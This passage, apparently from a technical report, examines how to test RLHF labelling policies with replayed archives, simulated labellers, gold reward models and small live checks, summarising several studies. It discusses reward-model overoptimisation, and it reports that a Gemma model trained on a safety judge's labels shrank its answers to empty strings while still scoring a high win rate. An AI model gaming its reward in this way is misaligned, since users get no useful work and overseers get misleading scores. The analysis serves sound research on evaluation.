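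*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the language model's latest answers during reinforcement learning and reports faster training and better results on a separate test set. This can help the reward model apply what it has learnt to answers that look different. But if no stored label penalises invented references, neither adaptation nor weighting can supply evidence that people dislike them.

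To decide how long to trust a replay, a team can have the trained model answer a sample of the stored prompts after each round and count how many of the new answers closely match one in the archive. The team should also read some of the matches, because an automatic measure may miss differences that people care about. If 90% of the answers have a good match after the first round and 40% after the third, the team could rely on the replay for the first round and label new pairs after that.

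## Can a simulated labeller judge the new answers?

When the trained model writes answers that nothing in the archive resembles, a test needs new labels. Researchers who can't pay people in every trial often have another model supply them. Each round then has four steps:

1. The trained model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The labelling policy chooses pairs of these answers and requests labels.
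3. A simulated labeller, which may be a reward model or a prompted language model, provides the labels.
4. The trained model learns from them, and the next round begins.

Using a simulated labeller restores the feedback loop that is missing from a replay, but no person has judged any of the new answers. The test measures how well a policy trains a model to produce answers the simulated labeller prefers, so the team needs separate evidence that people would agree with those preferences.

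### A fixed "gold" reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the ground truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking whichever answer it scored higher, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and recorded the gold score throughout.

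With people as the standard, every point on such a curve would need many new human labels. A gold model can score any answer almost for free. The gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation against the proxy continued. For reinforcement learning, it followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the trained model has moved from its starting point (it is the square root of the KL divergence between the two), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The formula peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, so a model that moves about 2.7 times as far as the best point loses everything it had gained.

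A team could compare labelling policies in the same way, by training a proxy on each policy's labels and seeing which leads to the highest gold score. If the label budget is too small, though, two policies would probably look the same, because proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

The formula also gives an estimate of how much fresh labels help. Splitting training into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final score. Going from one round to four therefore adds as much as going from four to sixteen. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round, and they left testing it to later work.

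When a gold reward model's score defines success, the test can't detect a mismatch between the labels and what people want. Reward models also resemble one another, so a proxy may imitate a gold model more easily than it would imitate people. Researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxy, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains as a way to mimic preferences too complex for the proxy to capture. The difference in size may not help much if both models share the same biases.

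### AlpacaFarm's noisy annotators

Unlike the gold model, people label inconsistently, and *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulates this. Its simulator uses 13 annotators built from several OpenAI models, with varied prompts and in-prompt examples, and flips 25% of their labels at random. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, compared with $300 for labels from crowdworkers. Before the flips, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%).

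A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often, but it gave misleading results. With human labels, pushing too hard for a high reward-model score eventually made models worse. With GPT-4's labels it didn't, and picking the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than reinforcement learning, contrary to the human results. GPT-4's labels were too consistent, and when Dubois and colleagues used the noisy annotators instead, the decline reappeared.

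They then trained models on simulated labels and on human labels, and had simulated and human judges respectively compare the answers with those of an older OpenAI model. These are the win rates for the six models they trained themselves:

| Training method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
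| Expert iteration (imitating the best answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| 52,000 demonstrations, no preference labels | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| 10,000 demonstrations (the starting model) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Imitating the winner of each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The often-quoted rank correlation of 0.98 includes four models that weren't trained for the study, such as GPT-4 and an untuned LLaMA, which are easy to rank. Without them, the correlation is 0.94. The four methods that used preference labels ranked in the same order with simulated labels as with human ones.

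This is good evidence for choosing a training method, but weaker evidence for choosing a labelling policy. Every method that used preferences learned from the same 10,000 pairs of answers, all written by the starting model, so the simulated annotators never labelled new answers for training as the model changed. The simulation also shrank the differences between methods. Reinforcement learning beat best-of-1,024 sampling by 4.4 points with human annotators but by only 1.8 in simulation, which is about the standard error of either score. Two sensible labelling policies may well differ by less than that.

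A simulator that imitates human labellers well doesn't necessarily produce good training labels, either. When people judged the model trained by reinforcement learning on the noisy simulated labels, it won 43% of comparisons, slightly fewer than the starting model.

### Which pairs get the noise

A labelling policy is sensitive to where the noise falls as well as how much there is. The simulators differ a lot on this. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, draw each label at random with the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives. The table shows how often each kind of simulated labeller would choose the answer with the lower score:

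| Simulated labeller | Near-tie (scores differ by 0.2) | Clear winner (scores differ by 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: always the higher score | 0% | 0% |
| Dubois and colleagues: random flips | 25% | 25% |
| Asghari and colleagues: Bradley-Terry draws | 45% | 5% |

If a simulated labeller flips labels at random, a second label is as useful on an obvious pair as on a near-tie, and choosing near-ties doesn't produce noisier labels than choosing pairs at random. People's labels are noisiest on close pairs, so a policy that does well with this simulated labeller may do badly with people.

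*DxHF* (2025) makes the noise adjustable. In its version, an AI scores both texts, and a setting $\beta$ determines how consistently the simulated annotator chooses the better one:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2)=\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_1-r_2)\big)$$

At $\beta=0$ every label is a coin toss, and at very large values of $\beta$ the label always favours the higher-scoring answer. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) also records a tie when the scores are close, and sets the cutoff so that about 27.5% of comparisons are ties, roughly the rate among real Arena users.

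If an archive contains repeated human labels for some pairs, a team can use them to set the simulated labeller's noise. It should check pairs with answers of similar quality separately from pairs with a clear winner, because the same overall error rate can come from very different error rates on the two groups.

### Good rankings from poor individual judgements

More recently, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with real people in *PRISM-X*. Each of 530 people from the earlier PRISM study talked to four language models and ranked them. The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's own description of their values and preferences. In one version GPT-4o ranked the real conversations, and in the other it held its own conversations first.

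| | Correlation with people's overall scores for the models | Picks the person's favourite of four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the real conversations | 0.99 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.98 | 32.3% |
| People's own ratings, compared with their rankings | not applicable | 68.8% |
| Guessing | not applicable | 25% |

The overall scores were almost perfect even though most individual judgements were wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancelled out over 1,855 rankings. The version with real conversations still put the top two models in the wrong order, but people had also found those two hard to separate.

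A labelling policy depends on individual judgements. A router is useful only if it finds the pairs on which a person would correct the AI, and a selector chooses its next batch using the labels it just received. So a simulator could rank finished models correctly and still be a poor test of a router or selector. Predicting one person's taste is admittedly harder than predicting which answer most people prefer, and GPT-4o is no longer a strong model.

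The simulated users also discussed different topics than the real users did and had much stronger position biases. If a simulator writes the prompts as well as the labels, the policy chooses from a different pool of pairs.

### A selector in a complete loop

*Random Is Hard to Beat* uses simulated labellers to test a selector on answers that the model generates as it trains. The models had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and were trained with online DPO. The selector first kept the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then chose the pairs of answers to those prompts with the largest gap in the model's own DPO score. Random selection used as many labels as the selector in every round.

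The study used six judges: an older reward model called DeBERTa, a safety reward model called Beaver, one of the Skywork reward models and three sizes of GPT-5. It covered harmless replies, helpful replies and general instructions, though not every judge and model on every task. The results contain 27 combinations, each with three seeds. Counting them by judge gives this picture:

| Judge | Combinations | Random choice has the higher win rate | Selector has the higher win rate | Large capability loss with random choice | Large capability loss with the selector |
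|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Beaver | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Skywork | 9 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A "large capability loss" here means an average drop of more than 5 points on seven standard benchmarks, which don't involve the judge. Random choice won 17 of the 27 comparisons, including all six with the strongest judges, though many of the differences could easily be due to chance.

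The judge that supplied the labels almost certainly scored the finished models too, although the paper is inconsistent about this. The method description mentions a separate judge for evaluation, but the metrics section says the judge used in each experiment did the scoring, a caption describes the GPT-5 models as both annotator and evaluator, and an appendix lists the same models for both jobs. A high win rate therefore shows only that the model learned to give answers that its labelling judge prefers.

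For example, when Gemma-2B trained on Beaver's labels, its average answer shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, which made them harmless but useless, yet the win rate was above 70%.

The selector's best results were also on the benchmarks. With Beaver as the judge, Gemma-2B had a large average loss with random choice of pairs, but not when the selector chose them. With DeBERTa as the judge, the loss was 12.4 points with random choice and 0.4 with the selector. Across all the tests of harmless replies, random choice led to four large losses and the selector to none, but on general instructions each led to three.

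Nine of the ten large losses have a standard deviation of at least 14 points across the three seeds, which is consistent with one of the three runs collapsing in each case. If so, about six of the 81 runs with random choice collapsed, compared with three of the 81 with the selector. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the claim that selection protects fragile models needs support from more runs.

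Each round of choosing and training took 181 seconds with the selector, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds with random choice. The paper describes this as hard to justify, which is fair when labels are almost free. With human labels, a batch of 64 pairs would cost $43 at Lee and colleagues' price, while three extra minutes on one GPU cost well under a dollar. The extra computing time would then matter little if the selector saved even a few labels, but this test gives little reason to expect that it would.

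### A much more favourable result

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also ran a full loop, with a very different result. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched ordinary offline RLHF using 200,000. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The simulated labeller was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each prompt, the Gemma model generated several answers, and the method chose which two to compare based on how uncertain their rewards were.

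The tenfold saving isn't all due to that choice. The offline baseline collected every answer from the starting model, whereas the new method kept updating both the reward model and the language model and included a change to the training rule that stopped performance from collapsing. A fairer test of the selector alone would compare it with the version of the online method that picks two answers at random. The paper's projected thousandfold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation.

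The Gemini reward model again supplied both the labels and the final scores. The study therefore shows that a model can learn this reward model's preferences from far fewer labels, but not that the same reduction is possible with labels from people. It also doesn't contradict *Random Is Hard to Beat*. That paper tested a different selector, compared it only with random choice, and trained its models without a separate reward model.

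### Why routers are harder to test

A simulated labeller can test a selector only if it prefers roughly what people prefer. Testing a router also requires its mistakes to differ from the AI labeller's and to fall on the same pairs as people's mistakes. If the simulated labeller is itself an AI, it may share the AI labeller's mistakes, which removes the difference the router is supposed to exploit.

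Suppose the simulated person and the AI are each right on 80% of pairs, and the correlation between their errors is $\phi$. The share of pairs on which only the simulated person is right is

$$0.8\times0.2\times(1-\phi)=0.16\,(1-\phi)$$

and this is the most that a perfect router could gain over the AI alone.

| Correlation between errors | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 points |
| 0.41 | 9.4 points |
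| 0.60 | 6.4 points |
| 1 | 0 |

The two middle values are correlations that Shi and colleagues found, one between people and Sonnet and the other between Gemini and Sonnet. At these accuracies, using Gemini to simulate the person would remove about a third of the possible gain. The remaining gain could also be on the wrong pairs, since Gemini may correct Sonnet where people wouldn't.

Several studies have found that AI judges share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between nine judges' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that $k$ correlated ones are worth is

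$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

which gives about 2.2 for these nine. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5.

Using a better model or another company's model may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or base architecture. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among highly accurate frontier judges, even from different providers. Choosing the strongest available model to simulate the labeller could therefore make the problem worse.

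*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It compares language models with a different kind of AI judge. Passing cases from one kind to the other helped little, because the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. A team that had used one of these language models to simulate the human reviewer might have concluded that human review was pointless.

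Adding random noise doesn't create the right kind of difference. Imagine a simulated person who copies the AI's label and flips it 25% of the time. On a group of pairs where the AI is right with probability $q$, the copy is right with probability

$$0.75q+0.25(1-q)=0.25+0.5q$$

which is higher than $q$ only if $q$ is below 50%. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, the AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences sent to people, and the people were right on 71.3%. The noisy copy would have been right on only about 55%, so the simulation would have shown routing doing harm where it actually helped.

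The error can also be in the opposite direction. If the simulated labeller also judges the results, as the gold model does, the test is as circular as one that uses a stored human label as its own reference.

The worst case is when the AI labeller, the simulated person and the judge share a weakness, such as a bias towards answers with invented references. The win rate will then rise whichever policy the team chooses.

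### Checking the simulated person first

If an archive has human and AI labels for the same pairs, a team can test whether a simulated person reproduces the difference between them. The team can train a reward model on half of the human labels to act as the simulated person, preferably starting from a different base model than the AI labeller's. It then replays the router twice on the other half, once with the real human labels and once with the simulated ones, and scores both runs against a separate reference.

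The two replays should show similar gains. If only the person is right on 9% of pairs in the replay with real people, but on just 4% in the simulated one, a router could gain less than half as much in the simulation. The team should also check that the router gains on the same kinds of pairs in both replays, since matching totals could hide errors that cancel out.

This check covers only the stored answers. Tang and colleagues' preference model became less accurate as the trained model's answers changed, and a simulated labeller could too. To test this, people could label 500 pairs from the last simulated round, which would cost $335 at Lee and colleagues' price. This would measure how often the simulated labeller agrees with people, to within about 2 percentage points. If agreement has fallen from 75% on the stored pairs to 60% on the new ones, a policy's lead in the later rounds is poor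 evidence that it would also lead with people.

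## Would people give the same labels if the policy were in use?

A replay uses the stored human labels it reveals as if people had given them under the new policy. But the people who labelled the archive probably saw easy and hard pairs mixed together, with no AI deciding what reached them. A router would send people mostly hard pairs. They might tire sooner, or get better at hard pairs with practice. Knowing that an AI had passed a pair on might also change how they judged it. By the time the router is running, the team may have new staff and new instructions, and people's views may have shifted.

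A small change in human accuracy can reverse the result of a replay. Suppose a router sends 2,000 of 10,000 pairs to people, and the AI is right on 72% of those 2,000. Routing adds 60 correct labels if the stored human labels are right on 75%, but loses 40 if live annotators are right on only 70%.

### Labels that depend on the rest of the queue

So far, each pair $i$ has had a single human result $H_i$, whichever other pairs people labelled. A more general version is

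$$H_i(d_1,\dots,d_n)$$

where $d_j$ is 1 if pair $j$ goes to a person. The result for pair $i$ can now depend on the whole list of choices. A replay assumes that it doesn't, so that $H_i$ is the same for every list that sends pair $i$ to a person. Palomba and colleagues make this assumption in their work on routers, under its usual name of the *stable unit treatment value assumption*. They also treat the human expert as a fixed function, with one answer for each item, and leave the effect of routing on human behaviour to future work.

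Fatigue and practice both violate the assumption that people would give the same labels, because an annotator's label on the 200th pair depends on how hard the first 199 were, and the policy chose those. A queue of near-ties might also violate it, if annotators who rarely see a clear winner start picking the longer answer to get through the work. These are all cases of interference, which here can change the label itself rather than only how useful another label is, as it did with selectors. Two routers that send the same pair to a person may therefore get different answers.

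New staff, new instructions and the passage of time change the labels whichever pairs the policy picks, so they aren't interference. They may distort a comparison less if it is between two routers that use equal numbers of human labels on similar pairs, since both would gain or lose about the same amount. These changes wouldn't cancel out in the same way in a comparison between a router and the AI alone, because only the router uses human labels.

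### How the fact-checkers changed with practice

Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study gives some idea of how stable human labels are, because they collected labels in several waves from the same pool of crowdworkers. The replay described earlier used the first wave. In the second, people rated only the 611 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.75 or lower, which resembles the queue a router would create. In the third, more practised raters rated the whole set again.

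The table shows the accuracy of people without AI help on the 280 sentences that the router sends them:

| Wave | Sentences in the queue | Individual ratings | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 1,918 | not reported | 71.3% |
| Second | The 611 with low AI confidence | 67.3% | not reported |
| Third | All 1,918 | 74.1% | about 78% |

(A chart caption gives 69.3% for the second wave.) The last figure is a calculation from the router's overall accuracy, which rose from 89.3% with the first wave's labels to 90.3% with the third's. The first and third waves had the same kind of queue, so the rise of about seven points in the majority verdict probably comes from practice, or from weaker raters dropping out. Some raters may also have remembered sentences from an earlier wave. The improvement came even though the third wave had fewer ratings per sentence (3.6 on average, compared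 with 5.5).

Individual ratings also improved by about seven points between the second and third waves, but the queue of sentences changed at the same time. Practice may explain the whole improvement, or people may have done worse in the second wave partly because they saw only difficult sentences. Testing this would require two groups of equally experienced raters, one with each queue.

The replay on old labels underestimated this router's gain over the AI alone. It showed a gain of 1.6 points, but the gain with the third wave's labels was 2.6.

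The second wave also tested whether AI help made people more accurate. One group had no help, and nine others each saw different parts of the AI's work. Only one kind of help made a significant difference across the 280 sentences. Raters who saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, six points more than unaided raters. This evidence raised accuracy by eight points on the sentences the AI had judged correctly and did not lower it on the others. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

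In a follow-up with more ratings per sentence, the majority verdict of raters who had the evidence was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the router's accuracy to 91.3%. Jain and colleagues point out that practice may have contributed, because people from all the earlier experiments could take part.

By the third wave, the evidence no longer helped significantly. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, were less accurate than those without help (70.0% compared with 74.1%). A team that replayed the second wave's labels would have chosen to show the evidence, and then paid for a tool its raters no longer needed.

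Pay made less difference. In the second wave, offering a bonus for accuracy raised accuracy without help from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Knowing that an AI passed the case on

When a router sends an item to an annotator, the annotator may know that an AI was unsure about it, and may even see the AI's answer. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested the effects of both by asking 198 people whether each of 80 wildlife-camera photographs from the Serengeti contained an animal. A router would have sent all 80 to a person, and the researchers chose them so that the AI was right on exactly half.

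Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's answer and 20 with both. The note alone raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. Averaged over photographs with and without the note, showing the AI's answer lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

The AI's answers did harm overall because people followed wrong ones more than right ones. Seeing its answer lowered people's scores by 8.7 points on photographs it got wrong and raised them by only 5.1 on those it got right. Without any message, people already agreed with the AI on 69.6% of its correct answers and 44.9% of its wrong ones, so its wrong answers could change more people's labels.

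Archived labels usually come from people who weren't told that an AI had deferred to them, as with the photographs that people labelled with 58.4% accuracy. Replaying a policy on such labels would therefore underestimate the accuracy of a live system that told people about the deferral, and might overestimate the accuracy of one that showed them the AI's answer. Bondi and colleagues also conclude that a system's performance won't necessarily match an estimate from historical human labels.

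The researchers suspect that the note made people concentrate harder, but they did not measure how long people took. The effect might wear off in live use. In the experiment, only some of the photographs in a session carried the note, whereas every item in a router's queue would carry it. The researchers do not expect these results to hold for other datasets or for people with different levels of expertise.

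In a later medical study, a similar message seems to have made people's decisions worse. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians descriptions of real hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, any of which could be present.

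Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions. The other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to mislead. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and deliberately hid a few correct ones too, since a real system would make such mistakes. The results for the conditions with a misleading prediction were:

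| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden, with a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Replays of medical routers normally assume that the first and last columns are the same. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test this difference properly.

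Tiredness may also explain some of the later mistakes, because every clinician did the cases without AI first. Missed treatments were about equally common in the two groups that used the AI, as one would expect if tiredness were the cause.

The study also shows why a team comparing old labels with new ones should look at more than accuracy. A reward model learns from the pattern of annotators' mistakes, so a new tendency to choose the longer or more cautious answer could matter even if annotators were right as often as before.

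### Hard pairs take longer

A replay usually assigns the same cost to every label. Margatina and Aletras object that simulations treat all items as equally quick to label, although items that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. Hard pairs cost more when a team pays annotators by the hour.

If a selector needs $n_s$ labels that take $t_s$ minutes each, and random choice needs $n_r$ labels that take $t_r$ minutes, the selector saves money on annotation only if

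$$n_s t_s < n_r t_r$$

In the earlier example, a selector reached the same accuracy with 20,000 labels as random choice did with 30,000. If the selector's pairs take one and a half times as long to label as randomly chosen pairs, the selector saves no labelling time.

The time saved in the wildlife study depends on how long each photograph takes to label. Bondi and colleagues assume that a difficult photograph takes 5 to 10 seconds and an easy one takes 1 second. Their router would send people about 1,000 of the 109,000 photographs that arrive each month, and they estimate that this would reduce the work from 302 hours to about 3. But 302 hours is the time needed to label every photograph at 10 seconds each. With the easy ones at 1 second, labelling everything would take about 33 hours. The router would still save most of the work, but the 1% of photographs it sends to people would take about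 8% of those 33 hours.

In *How well does active learning actually work?*, Baldridge and Palmer (2009) timed real annotators documenting a language. Their expert did best with the examples on which the model was most uncertain, and gained little from machine-suggested labels. Their non-expert did best with random examples and suggested labels. Baldridge and Palmer conclude that studies should measure savings in time and that selection methods should adapt to the annotator. A replay that counts labels can't reveal this difference between annotators, and might lead a team of beginners to adopt a selection method that suits experts.

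Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers also slowed down. They completed about 25 ratings an hour in the first wave and 14 in the second, so at an hourly wage each rating cost about 1.8 times as much. Harder sentences may be part of the reason, but most groups in the second wave also had AI output to read, and every form of help increased the time per sentence. In the third wave, which included easy sentences again and gave three of the four groups AI help, they completed 13 an hour. At the second wave's pace, the 1,540 ratings used for the original router result would have taken about 108 hours instead of 61.

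If the archive records how long each label took, a team can give the policy a budget in hours and deduct the recorded time for each request. Otherwise, the team can time annotators on a few hundred pairs and estimate how labelling time varies with the AI's confidence. Either way, the times come from the old queue, and annotators may work at a different pace in the new one.

### A small live check

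A team can test whether the stored labels still hold without running the whole policy live:

1. Take a random sample of the stored pairs that the new policy would send to people.
2. Mix half of the sample into the new queue and half into an ordinary queue, with nothing to mark these pairs as a test.
3. Assign annotators to the two queues at random, and record their labels and the time they take.
4. Score both groups against the same separate reference.

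A difference between the groups is an effect of the new queue, including any message about the AI. The team can also compare the ordinary group's labels with the stored labels for the same pairs. A difference between these labels points to new staff, new instructions or the passage of time.

The number of labels depends on how small a change the team wants to detect. If accuracy is $p_1$ in one queue and $p_2$ in the other, each group needs about

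$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

labels. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when the queues have the same accuracy, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For a fall from 75% to 70%,

$$n=\frac{7.85\times(0.1875+0.21)}{0.05^2}\approx1{,}250$$

The table gives two other cases, with costs at Lee and colleagues' price of $0.67 per label:

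| Fall in accuracy | Labels per group | Cost of both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 75% to 65% | 330 | $440 |
| 75% to 70% | 1,250 | $1,700 |
| 75% to 73% | 7,500 | $10,000 |

Checking for a two-point fall would cost more than relabelling the whole pool of 10,000 pairs. The check is therefore useful mainly when people did much better than the AI in the replay on the pairs they would receive, because then only a large fall would change the decision.

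Having both groups label the same pairs reduces the number needed. If exactly one of the two labels is right on 25% of pairs, a paired test can detect the five-point fall with about 780 pairs instead of 1,250 in each group.

The formula also treats every label as independent, but one annotator's labels tend to be right or wrong together. With 20 annotators in each group, even a correlation of 0.01 between labels from the same person raises the number of labels needed from 1,250 to about 3,300. Having many annotators label a few pairs each is better, though they must stay long enough for fatigue to show. More labels are also needed if the team has only the old stored labels to compare with. If these are right on 75% of pairs, a five-point fall in accuracy appears as a fall of only 2.5 points in agreement, and each group needs about 6,000 labels.

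A single check can't detect changes that take months, such as the improvement among Jain and colleagues' raters. Once the router is running, the team can use a coin toss to decide who labels a random 5% of pairs. With 10,000 pairs a month, about 250 of these would go to people, at a cost of roughly $170. This keeps the overlap that later replays need and supplies labels every month from people working in the current queue. The team can compare these labels over time to see whether human accuracy is changing.

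### Combining a few human labels with many AI labels

*Prediction-powered inference* can get more out of a small number of fresh human labels when the aim is to estimate an average. Suppose a team wants to know how often people would prefer a new model's answer to an old model's, over $N$ pairs. An AI labels all of them, and people label a random sample $S$ of $n$ pairs. Let $f_i$ be 1 if the AI prefers the new model's answer on pair $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $Y_i$ be the same for a person. The estimate is

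$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}(Y_i-f_i)$$

The first term is the AI's answer for the whole set. The second is the average difference between the human and AI labels on the pairs that have both, which corrects the AI's bias. This is the doubly robust formula again, for the case in which every pair had the same chance $n/N$ of a human label.

Suppose the AI prefers the new model on 60% of 10,000 pairs, and people label a random 500 of them. On those 500, the AI prefers the new model 62% of the time and people prefer it 56% of the time. The AI's figure is six points too high, so we subtract six from 60% and estimate that people would prefer the new model on 54% of all the pairs. The human labels alone would have given 56%, but judging by the AI's labels, the new model probably did slightly better on this sample than on the whole set.

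The estimate is right on average even if the AI is badly biased. Its precision depends on how well the AI predicts individual human labels, because its variance is approximately

$$\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\text{Var}(Y-f)}{n}$$

With thousands of AI labels, the first term is tiny. The second is small only if people and the AI usually agree. If they often disagree, the correction is so noisy that the team would do better to ignore the AI. A refined version avoids this by multiplying $f_i$ by a weight $\lambda$ in both places. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 means ignoring the AI, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. The team can estimate the best value from the data.

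For the example, the table shows how many human labels would give the same precision on their own:

| Agreement between people and the AI | Human labels bought | Worth, original formula | Worth, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 500 | 400 | 580 |
| 78% | 500 | 540 | 700 |
| 90% | 500 | 1,140 | 1,280 |

Lee and colleagues' AI agreed with people on summaries 78% of the time. At that rate, the original formula adds almost nothing, while the best weight makes 500 human labels as useful as about 700. That is a useful reduction, but the team still needs hundreds of human labels. The AI and people would probably agree less often on the hard pairs in a router's queue, which would make the reduction smaller.

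The same formula can update an archive, with old human labels in place of the AI's. The team uses the stored labels for the whole set and corrects them with fresh labels on a random sample. The fresh labels have to come from people working in the new queue, because if they are collected separately, without the router's stream of hard pairs or its messages, the correction will leave out the effects of both.
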